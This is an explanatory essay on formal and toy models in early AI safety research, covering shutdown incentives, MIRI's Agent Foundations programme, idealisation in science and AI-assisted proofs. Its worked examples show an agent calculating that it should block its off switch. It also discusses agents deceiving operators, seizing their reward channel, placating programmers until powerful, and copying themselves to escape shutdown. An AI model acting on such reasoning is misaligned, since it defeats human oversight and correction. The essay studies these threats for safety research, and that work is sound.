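# Formal models in early AI safety research and their simplifying assumptions

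## What a formal model of an AI system is

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, and several of its central worries began as informal arguments that a machine would resist shutdown, gather far more resources than it seemed to need, or cause harm by following a badly written goal. Over the past two decades, researchers have turned some of these arguments into formal models. A formal model is a mathematical description of a situation, precise enough that other people can prove or compute what follows from it. To keep the mathematics manageable, modellers make simplifying assumptions that they know are false or incomplete, such as that the machine can calculate without limit or that its human operator never errs. A toy model takes this simplification to an extreme because it is meant to give insight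 rather than predictions.

### From a sentence to a calculation

The plausible claim that a machine with a goal will try to stay switched on does not specify what the machine can do about its switch, how likely anyone is to use it, or how much the goal suffers if they do. Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an earlier essay on the same website, had supplied a decision rule that makes this argument calculable. The robot maximises expected utility, and a future in which it is unplugged has very low utility.

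Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, a decision has acts, which the decision-maker can perform, states, which lie outside the decision-maker's control, and outcomes, which result from the two together. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, given that act, and adds up the results:

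EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The decision depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their ranking, so a modeller's casual choice of utilities may determine the answer.

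A model of the chess robot needs the same parts. Suppose the robot's two possible actions for the coming week are leaving its off switch alone and blocking it. If it leaves the switch alone, the operator will turn the robot off at the start of the week with probability 0.3. Blocking the switch reduces that probability to 0.05 but takes time, so the robot will play 90 games instead of 100 if it stays on. Utility is the number of good games.

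| Action | Chance of shutdown | Games if it stays on | Games if it goes off | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.30 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Block the switch | 0.05 | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |

The robot in this model is an agent, meaning a system that observes, chooses actions and, as the modeller describes it, pursues a goal. Words such as "choose" and "prefer" are shorthand for one number being larger than another. The calculation contains no term for fear or a survival instinct, which partly answers the objection, reported by Omohundro, that the argument applies only to evolved or emotional creatures.

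The conclusion that blocking is better depends, though, on the table's actions, probabilities and utilities, and on the machine maximising expected utility. If the probability that the operator uses the switch is below 0.145, leaving it alone is better. If shutdown is also worth 100, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 100, against 90.5 for blocking it. Omohundro concedes that the argument fails for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but says that few real systems have them.

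The list of actions in a model is also an assumption. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. If a program can choose only among legal moves, blocking a switch is not one of its possible actions. This objection seems right about ordinary chess programs, but it is weaker for a machine that can act in the physical world or on a computer network. The post itself raises the case of programs with a wider search space.

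### Beliefs, states and policies

The 0.3 in the table can come from a prior, which is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about its operator. A strict operator turns machines off in half of all weeks, and a relaxed one does so in a tenth of them. If the robot gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, the overall chance that the operator turns it off in a given week is 0.3.

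Suppose the robot now watches the operator leave a similar machine running for four weeks. A relaxed operator would do this with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a strict one with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, raises the probability that the operator is relaxed to 91 per cent. The chance of shutdown falls to about 0.135, and leaving the switch alone now scores 86.5, against 85.5 for blocking it. The robot's goal and decision rule have not changed. If the robot had started out 90 per cent sure that the operator was strict, the same evidence would leave the chance of shutdown at about 0.28, and the robot would still block the switch.

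A model of a single choice rarely captures a machine that acts over days or years, so researchers mostly use the Markov decision process. This is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by rewarding it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process as having a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability for each state and action, and a reward function that returns a number for each move. "State" here means the whole situation at a given moment, including the parts that the agent can influence, which is broader than the decision theorist's use of the word. The odds of reaching each possible next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The designer supplies the goal through the rewards. In a maze example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation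 Learning* (2025), a reward of −1 for every time step encourages the agent to find the shortest path.

A model of the chess robot with only two states, "on" and "off", can show how the choice of time limit affects which policy yields more games. While on, the robot plays ten games a day, and each night the operator turns it off for good with probability 0.1. Under the hands-off policy, the robot never touches the switch. Under the blocking policy, it spends the first day blocking the switch instead of playing, which cuts the nightly risk to 0.02 starting that night. Over five days, the hands-off policy yields more games on average, about 41 against 38. Over six days, the blocking policy yields slightly more, 47.1 against 46.9. With no time limit, the expected totals are 100 games for the hands-off policy and 490 for the blocking policy.

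### Models, theorems, simulations and experiments

The arithmetic so far covers particular numbers. A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions. Suppose that blocking costs nothing and lowers the chance of shutdown from g to f. The gain in expected utility is then

EU(block) − EU(leave) = (g − f) × (U(on) − U(off))

which is positive whenever blocking works at all and staying on is worth more than going off. Every agent of this kind blocks its switch, whatever the exact values.

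*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley, which replaces the utility function with six assumptions about preferences and choice. Among these are that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by reasoning backwards from its own later choices, and that it cares about tampering with a shutdown button only because of the consequences. Thornley proved from these assumptions that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing. Thorstad accepts the proof and does not dispute five of the assumptions, but objects to applying the theorem when a human has asked the machine to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing to run may end badly, which can reverse the preference that the theorem starts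 from. A machine with some regard for human wishes would also not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. An advocate of the theorem can reply that a dangerous machine might have no such regard, but Thorstad answers that this is a further premise that needs to be defended.

Many models are too complicated to solve on paper, so researchers run them on a computer. A simulation explores only some of the possible settings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* warns that it may therefore miss important features of the model. Thorstad describes a simulation by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves square by square, collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They rewarded agents for showing no tendency towards longer or shorter games while still collecting as many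 coins as each game's length allowed. The agents came close to the best possible score on both counts, which is good evidence that the method works on such boards. Thorstad objects that an agent that is neutral about length passes up whatever coins a longer game would have brought, and that one can draw a board on which this loss is as large as one likes.

Only experiments on trained systems provide evidence about what those systems do, and even that evidence may not generalize far. For example, the shutdown tests on language models that Thorstad reviews involved no serious harm, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance to shutdown.

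### Three ways of simplifying

Other sciences have used deliberately false assumptions for centuries, and philosophers of science have learned a good deal about when this is safe. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. One of Weisberg's kinds, Galilean idealisation, takes its name from a 1985 paper by Ernan McMullin. In this kind, the scientist distorts a problem in order to solve it and expects to correct the distortion later. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon, with no expectation of restoring the rest. Models in AI safety use three simplifications in particular, and each can fail in a different way.

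One way to simplify a model is to leave out a disturbance. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022), a set of notes on McMullin, works through the case of a body falling through a thin medium. With drag, its speed after t seconds is (g/µ)(1 − e^(−µt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and µ measures the drag. Without drag, it is gt. If µ is 0.01 per second, the formulas give 9.75 and 9.80 metres per second after one second, so the omission hardly matters. After a hundred seconds, they give about 620 and 980 metres per second.

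In the chess model, a power cut that is equally likely under either action shrinks both expected utilities in the same proportion, so the modeller can safely ignore it. But if there is a one-in-five chance that a guard immediately notices the tampering and turns the robot off anyway, the expected utility of blocking the switch falls from 85.5 to 68.4, below the 70 for leaving it alone. Whether an omitted factor matters therefore depends on whether it affects one action more than another, not just on its size.

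Another way to simplify is to take a quantity to its limit. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom treats the nucleus as infinitely heavy, and models in AI safety often treat computing power as infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is legitimate when a real system's behaviour gets closer to the behaviour at the limit as the system itself gets closer to the limit. This condition can fail in very simple cases. If two chess robots are never turned off, and one plays ten games a day while the other plays five, the faster robot's total is twice as large over any finite period. Over an infinite period both totals are infinite, so they no longer show which robot plays more. Modellers usually avoid this problem by discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, but the discount rate is then another assumption.

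The third move treats one subproblem as solved in order to study another. McMullin, quoted by Bakshi, credited Galileo with the insight that one understands a complex situation by "first taking the causal lines separately and then combining them". For example, a safety researcher might assume that designers can already specify the right goal, and study only whether a machine that rewrites its own program would keep that goal.

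Combining the omitted factors is the hard part. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue from examples in economics that scientists can seldom just reverse their simplifications, because the omitted factors may depend on one another and adding them back can alter what was already in the model. Thorstad's point about shutdown requests fits this description, since adding the human back changes the machine's beliefs about what happens if it stays on, which the simpler calculation held fixed.

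Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, are more hopeful. They agree that no one ever restores the full complexity of the world, but argue that no one needs to. For example, Sommerfeld refined the energy levels predicted by Bohr's model of the atom by adding the effects of relativity, though he still treated the proton as having no inner structure. His theory reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly. By relaxing one assumption at a time, a modeller can learn how far to trust a result, and this is a realistic standard for models of AI systems as well.

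### The standard assumptions

Most formal models in AI safety rest on some selection from the following:

- Unlimited computation: the agent can carry out any calculation, however long, at no cost.
- Agent-environment separation: the agent stands outside its world and touches it only through observations and actions.
- Goals given in advance: the agent starts with a finished utility or reward function.
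- Perfect optimisation: the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- Known probabilities: the agent knows how likely each result of each action is, or has a prior that does not rule out the truth.
- A rational human: the people in the model know what they want and act on it without mistakes.
- Very few time steps: the whole interaction takes one, two or three moves.

Several of these assumptions came with the tools used to build the models. Reinforcement learning by definition separates the agent from everything external to it, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers often simplify further by letting the agent observe the full state of its environment. The assumption that the human is rational has weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, and says that it wrongly predicts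 how they do decide in many real situations. A model whose human operator maximises expected utility therefore uses a normative theory to describe human behaviour.

*Human Control* (2023), which studies machines that receive a single instruction to shut down, explicitly defends the short time span. It treats a one-step interaction as a snapshot of a longer process in which the machine could shut down at any moment. In the chess example, this works only if the value of still being on tonight includes all future games. If only today's games count, leaving the switch alone yields ten games and blocking it yields none. But a robot that is still on tomorrow can expect 100 more games with the switch intact and 500 with it blocked. When those games are included, leaving the switch alone today is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 and blocking it is worth 0.98 × 500 = 490, which are the totals for the two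 policies with no time limit.

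## Why researchers formalise safety problems before the systems exist

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about a decade studying how machines with unlimited computing power should work, although nobody expects to build one. From 2013, much of MIRI's effort went into Agent Foundations, a programme of mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions.

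Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme's open problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and Nate Soares defended its method in a 2015 essay for MIRI. They argue that trial and error is too dangerous a way to develop machines more capable than people, and that testing does not remove the danger because tests cover only the features of the world that the testers thought to include. Designers therefore need to understand exactly what problem their machine should solve, and if nobody could solve that problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands it yet. A solution in principle would supply the concepts that practical designs need, whatever form those designs take.

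### Why testing might not be enough

A machine that plans better than its makers could do irreversible damage the first time it fails, and it might pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Soares and Fallenstein expected such a machine to have incentives, by default, to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. Soares granted that trial and error had served AI well, since researchers had improved neural networks for years without a good theory of why they worked, and had produced many useful applications. But a faulty image classifier does little harm, and its developers can try again.

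Researchers concluded that developers should know in advance why a system will behave well. This means knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Theorists could not explain why a particular system would work until someone had designed it, but they could start describing the problem straight away.

Both MIRI documents use an experiment from 2002 to show how tests can mislead. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Such an algorithm tries many candidate designs, keeps the ones that score best and varies them to make the next batch. One winning design did not use the circuit board's capacitors, which human engineers consider essential in an oscillator. It used the board's tracks as a radio receiver, picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby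 computer and amplified it.

Bird and Layzell's circuit worked in their laboratory but would have failed in a room without a computer, because it relied on radio signals that its tracks picked up from one nearby. If they had run the search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, no amount of testing would have shown them that circuit tracks can pick up radio signals. Soares concluded that testing is essential but insufficient, and that designers also need to understand how a search process arrives at its solutions.

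The example also counts against formal models. A mathematician describing the board would probably have left out radio too, and could then have proved a theorem about the model that did not hold for the circuit. Running the search on real hardware exposed the trick. A theory of search processes would help if it led designers to expect solutions that use anything available, but they can learn that from the anecdote.

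Some critics thought developers could make AI safe by starting to test it early. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's essay, suggested raising a population of a hundred childlike AIs, copying the safest designs and repeating the process as the systems became more capable. This would work only if dangerous tendencies appeared while the systems were still weak. Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI, accepted in 2017 that some failures would appear only in very capable systems. But he thought that if designers lacked some basic understanding, at least a few of the resulting failures would probably come early enough to learn from.

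Soares's reply to Dewey was milder than the original argument. Soares wrote that a serious design flaw would most likely mean the system did not work at all, or was misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. The danger was that they would not be able to work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. This worry is more plausible than a catastrophe at the first mistake, and it is still a reason to start the theory early.

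### Chess with unlimited computing power

Unbounded analysis means asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on a real machine. The standard precedent is computer chess, which both MIRI documents discuss.

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it. Poe relied partly on knowledge of stagecraft and partly on a claim about all machines. In a calculation of the sort Charles Babbage's engine could perform, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. But in chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent may do something unexpected. Poe inferred that no mechanism could ever play the game.

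In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play chess perfectly. The method treats chess as a tree, in which each position branches into every position that a legal move can reach. The machine starts from the final positions, which are wins, draws or losses, and works backwards. If White is to move and at least one move leads to a position that is won for White, the current position is also won for White. If every move leads to a position that is won for Black, the current position is lost for White. Otherwise it is a draw. Repeating this step back to the opening labels every position, and the machine chooses moves that lead to the best label available. The tree is finite because the game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Poe's point about the opponent doesn't matter here, because the machine considers every possible reply and doesn't need to predict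 which one the opponent will choose.

No computer can run this program. If each position allows 30 moves, looking ten moves ahead, five for each side, means following about 590 trillion lines of play. Shannon therefore also described programs that search a smaller tree and judge the positions at its edge by a rough measure, such as which side has more pieces. Later programmers added ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply strong enough to rule it out. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

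A solution in principle can be a long way from a working machine. MIRI claimed only that it has to come first. Someone with Poe's understanding of machine chess could not have begun to write Deep Blue, because they could not have thought of pruning a search tree without first having the idea of one. Soares and Fallenstein add that it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess shortcut without knowing what it was a shortcut for.

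Chess fits this argument unusually well. The rules define winning completely, and nothing outside the board matters. Deep Blue also searched part of the game tree that Shannon's ideal program searches in full. Chess therefore comes close to meeting the condition for treating a quantity as infinite, which is that real systems approach the ideal as they grow. It is much less clear that any of this holds for a machine that acts in the physical world.

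### The diamond machine

As an example, Soares asked what program to run on a computer the size of Jupiter if its only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer is connected to the internet and can use robotic factories and laboratories. Diamond means carbon atoms that are each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and the exercise assumes that nobody minds what the machine takes apart to get the carbon.

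Some tasks would be easy on such a computer. One would be answering questions about pictures displayed by an indestructible box that scores the answers. The computer can treat every program up to a certain length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards the programs that don't match its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones among the rest, and chooses the answers that they predict will score well. In principle, the same method handles any problem in which the score comes from outside, and it underlies AIXI, the subject of the next section. If the box were breakable, however, the best-scoring plan would very likely be to open it and set the score to its maximum.

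The diamond problem does not give the machine a score, so the machine has to predict the future and measure how much diamond the prediction contains. But its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that it can run and cannot interpret. Suppose one hypothesis keeps a list of atoms and their bonds, another describes the same laboratory in terms of quantum fields, and both predict the same camera images. A rule that counts carbon atoms with four bonds works on the atomic hypothesis, but there is nothing for it to count in the quantum one. If new evidence favours the quantum description, the goal no longer refers to anything in the machine's world-model. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, which is how to find the things a goal refers to in a world-model built from different concepts.

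A supervisor could avoid the problem by pressing a reward button whenever the machine seems to be helping to make diamond, but the button has the same weakness as a scoring box that the machine can tamper with. Soares and Fallenstein expected a very capable agent to seize its reward channel, and thought that punishing its attempts would only encourage it to placate its programmers until it was powerful enough to succeed. If anything, more computing power makes this worse.

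### Whether unlimited computing power changes the problem

Cannell objected that the diamond problem might look so hard because it assumes unlimited computing power. A machine with vast computing power will extrapolate its model of the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, so its designers need a goal that makes sense in all of them. A child, by contrast, starts with a small model of the world and simple wants, which develop together. Soares answered that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because a machine can always leave it unused.

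This is right about whether a solution exists, but researchers who make the assumption may still look for it in the wrong place, as another commenter on the essay argued. A machine with unlimited resources can replace all its rough descriptions of the world with a single exact one, and its designers then worry about what happens if the exact one contains no carbon atoms. A real machine would lack the resources to do this. It would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them, and its designers would have to ensure that "carbon atom" referred to the same things in each. The commenter expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that version of the problem anyway, because every generally capable system would need a solution.

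Eli Sennesh, who also took part in the discussion, thought that assuming unlimited computing power creates some of the paradoxes that theorists must resolve. For instance, two agents with unlimited computing power cannot fully reason about each other. Sennesh preferred to begin with a finite machine and ask what happens as its resources grow. A theorem might then show that a design becomes more cautious about its goals as it gains computing power, and at what rate. That would be more useful to an engineer than a result about the infinite case alone.

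These objections are weaker against arguments that something is impossible or impractical. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) adopts the principle that if a method is inefficient even for ideal, capable agents, people should avoid it in practice, where agents malfunction and fail to cooperate. Real agents usually face the ideal agent's difficulties plus some of their own. But some difficulties, like Sennesh's paradoxes, come from the idealisation itself, so a modeller still has to check the source of the obstacle.

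### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Luke Muehlhauser's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* describes the path that MIRI hoped to follow, using the study of causation as an example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what, and some held that only experiments could show it. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others proved that one can sometimes infer causes from observations alone, and engineers turned this mathematics into software that does so in seconds. Soares's essay adds the examples of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a consistent foundation after centuries of paradoxes. *Agent foundations*, a later essay in defence of the field, also appeals to the theory of computation. It argues that once researchers had a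 definition that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking their answers against the world.

These precedents are all successes chosen with hindsight, and a fair count would include the theories that led nowhere. Even some of the successes are disputed. Soares told Cannell that the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, gave way once Pearl and others worked out a proper theory of uncertain reasoning. Cannell recalled that Pearl's methods took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-built systems dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades afterwards. Neural networks eventually replaced most of those systems, and Cannell thought neural network research advances far more by intuition and experiment than by proof.

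Muehlhauser thought that people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. For example, some sophisticated thinkers wrongly declared that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses, had completely solved the problem of learning from experience. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it assumes the predictor is separate from the world it predicts.

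Sometimes a modeller simplifies away the part of the problem that was confusing. Suppose the problem is how a machine could trust a more advanced machine it is about to build. If the model lets the builder simulate its successor exactly, the builder can see in advance what the successor will do, and researchers learn nothing about how trust could work. If a paper was surprisingly easy to write, its model may have this flaw.

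In other cases the confusing part survives in the model as an undefined term. A theorist who wants to allow for a machine that might drop an anvil on its own processor could write

EU(act) = Σ P(observations, given the act) × U(observations) + R(act)

where R(act) stands for the value of everything the act does to the machine's own hardware and reasoning. The formula looks complete, but it merely gives a name to the part that nobody knows how to calculate. Trying to write the program reveals the gap, even if no computer could ever run the result, because the programmer gets stuck at the line that computes R.

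Outlining a program does not catch every error. Programmers often run a program and find that they were wrong about what it does, but a program that needs unlimited computing power cannot be run. Such mistakes can survive for years. Theorists worked on tiling agents (agents that build similar successors), one of MIRI's problems, entirely on paper for roughly nine years.

Researchers usually respond by stating exactly what the model left out and making it a new desideratum, a requirement that any solution must meet. Critics can then show where a proposed solution fails to meet it. In the successor example, a machine must be larger than whatever it simulates exactly, so the model covers only machines that build something weaker than themselves. The new desideratum is that a machine can approve a successor without knowing each of its future actions. This makes the problem harder but closer to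 the original concern.

### How MIRI chose its problems

To find problems, Soares asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were much simpler. This method produces far more questions than a small group can study, and MIRI's research team had three members in 2015. Soares and Fallenstein used four filters to narrow the list.

| Filter | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
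| Tractable | Precise problems that allow progress now | Most of the work of aligning a particular design, which has to wait for the design |
| Uncrowded | Problems that ordinary AI research may not solve | Program verification, which is crucial but already had an active field |
| Focused | Tools for making a system aligned in particular | Work that mainly makes systems more intelligent |
| Not safely delegated | Work that people must do before they can trust machines with the rest | Computer vision and language processing |

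The problems that remained included how an agent should model a world that it is part of, make decisions, and handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but would take too long to work out. Others concerned designs that tolerate human error and ways for a machine to learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that some of these problems sounded like general AI theory and that progress on them might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, so they applied the "focused" filter more loosely than they had stated it.

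Early AI safety researchers had two reasons for not delegating some of the work to machines. First, an automated engineer can improve a vision system even if it sees poorly, but a machine with an incentive to manipulate its programmers is a bad choice for designing machines without that incentive. Second, people need to understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for faster approximations to Bayes' rule, but without that knowledge they could only ask for good ways to change one's mind, and would struggle to tell whether the answer was right.

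### Dewey's review

Dewey's 2017 review covered MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design, which aimed at a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this work, but Dewey found none of them very persuasive. Dewey relied instead on the simple argument that people who do not understand what they are building will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake in a very powerful system could be disastrous.

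Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design errors could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the first advanced systems, putting the chance that it would at roughly 25 per cent. He had found no case in which a complete theory of this type had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Practical approximations to the theory might also require too many resources or lose the properties that made it attractive.

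Dewey lowered his estimate further because of reviews of five MIRI papers that seven computer science professors and a graduate student had written for Open Philanthropy. The reviews suggested that the work would do little to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured while little other alignment research took place. He was cautious about this evidence because MIRI's decision theory, which he thought highly of as philosophy, had also won few advocates among philosophers.

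Dewey then considered the alternative of training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He was about 75 per cent confident that this was more promising than MIRI's theory, and cited an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano that such a machine would not need to understand people perfectly. With even a rough understanding, it would know that people do not want to be killed, and it would improve by asking them what to do. If that approach worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so Dewey lowered his estimate of the chance that the theory would be very helpful to about 10 per cent. He still favoured funding MIRI at about its existing size, partly because few others would support the work.

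Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that Bayesian reasoning was a better test, because its justifications remain useful in machine learning. Soares also worried about small decisions that become hard to reverse. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later.

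Dewey's guess about what advanced AI would look like has held up well. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and the main way to align them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards them for responses that people prefer. That does not settle whether such training is safe enough. The founders of Resolution, a research organisation launched in June 2026, complain that most methods used at AI companies work without giving any principled insight into whether or when they will fail. Soares made a similar complaint in 2015.

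### The end of MIRI's team and its successor

MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. That June, it said that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. The theory had advanced more slowly than AI, but no theorem had failed and nobody had refuted the argument for the programme.

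The chess example leaves out the danger of developing a theory too late. Building Deep Blue before Shannon wrote his paper would have done no serious harm, and the 47 years between the two hurt nobody. But a safety theory that arrives 47 years after the systems it describes is too late to help the people who build them.

Several of the researchers have since regrouped at Resolution, which brings together staff from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the members as Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and says they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their first projects concern the nature of concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. Resolution's funding includes a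 $160M grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Dewey worked (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

If superintelligence comes soon, Gillen expects this research, like most AI safety work, to be of little use, and he considers efforts to delay superintelligence generally more important. The team joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up their research.

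### Delegating the proofs

AI systems can now do much of the mathematics that MIRI's researchers once expected to do themselves. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. The following month, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that a central lattice problem that matters for cryptography is hard to solve even approximately.

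AI systems have also proved theorems for an alignment research programme. Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) are developing a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the theory's eventual uses should include formal proofs that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. In one part of the project, the researchers are looking for fast prediction methods that provably make few mistakes on sequences with a simple structure.

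Kosoy had defined two measures of how simple a sequence is. One is the size of the smallest program that builds it by interleaving shorter sequences, as abc and 123 interleave to give a1b2c3. The other is the number of instructions needed to build it by copying evenly spaced symbols from earlier positions to later ones. Kosoy had a fast predictor with a good guarantee for the copying measure and wanted one for the interleaving measure. She had proved that, for a sequence of length n, the copying measure exceeds the interleaving measure by at most a factor of about n^(1/3), and asked whether the bound could be improved. If the true factor had grown very slowly with n, the existing predictor would have worked for both measures.

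*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) proves that the best exponent is 1/4, a result found by AI agents. For a sequence of 100 million symbols, this reduces the factor from about 460 to 100, ignoring constants, but it also proves that the factor grows too fast for the old predictor's guarantee to carry over as Kosoy had hoped. OpenAI's Codex first found a weaker result with an exponent of 1/6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus then reached 1/4. The agents also drafted the text and wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

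Matthias Mayer chose the research directions, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and decided which proofs to use. Codex audited the full paper four times. Three times it found errors, which the agents corrected. Mayer also noticed a gap concerning a special class of programs. The theorem is about prediction and does not show that any system is safe. But it answers a question that a safety theorist had posed, and because Lean checked the proof, nobody has to trust the motives of the agents that wrote it. For the proof itself, this removes one of Soares and Fallenstein's two reasons for not delegating such work.

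Their other reason, that people must first understand what they are asking for, still holds. Discussing OpenAI's results, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives an example. If an AI system is asked to formalise "3/2 = 1.5" and doesn't specify the type of number, Lean assumes whole numbers and rounds down, so the system can prove that 3/2 = 1. A, safety theorem could have the same problem. Suppose it states that an agent never resists shutdown, but defines shutdown as one particular process stopping. Lean would accept a valid proof about an agent that first copies itself to another computer.

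A correct theorem does not establish how much it matters for a real system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what a result implies, on which experts may disagree. It argues that even when AI systems are not deceptive, training them on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents that share training data and internal parameters may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

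Delegation has gone further where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures of language models. Anthropic reports that the agents' method outperformed ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on the relevant failure. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Most of the problems on MIRI's list were of that sort.

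Researchers have had mixed results so far using AI to develop new theory. In a March 2026 discussion, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported that language models were good at finding relevant known facts but "almost always useless" for anything novel. A later comment said that newer models had improved at what earlier ones already did fairly well, but that it was too early to judge the rest. Mayer's result is more encouraging, though Kosoy had already supplied the definitions and a precise question. The founders of Resolution suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and think that the best human researchers are still better than AI systems at judging which theorems to prove. They plan to leave such choices largely to people for now. They also plan to check theory against experiment, because their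 theories will be toy models and even a formal proof will leave room for doubt.

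## AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation outside its world

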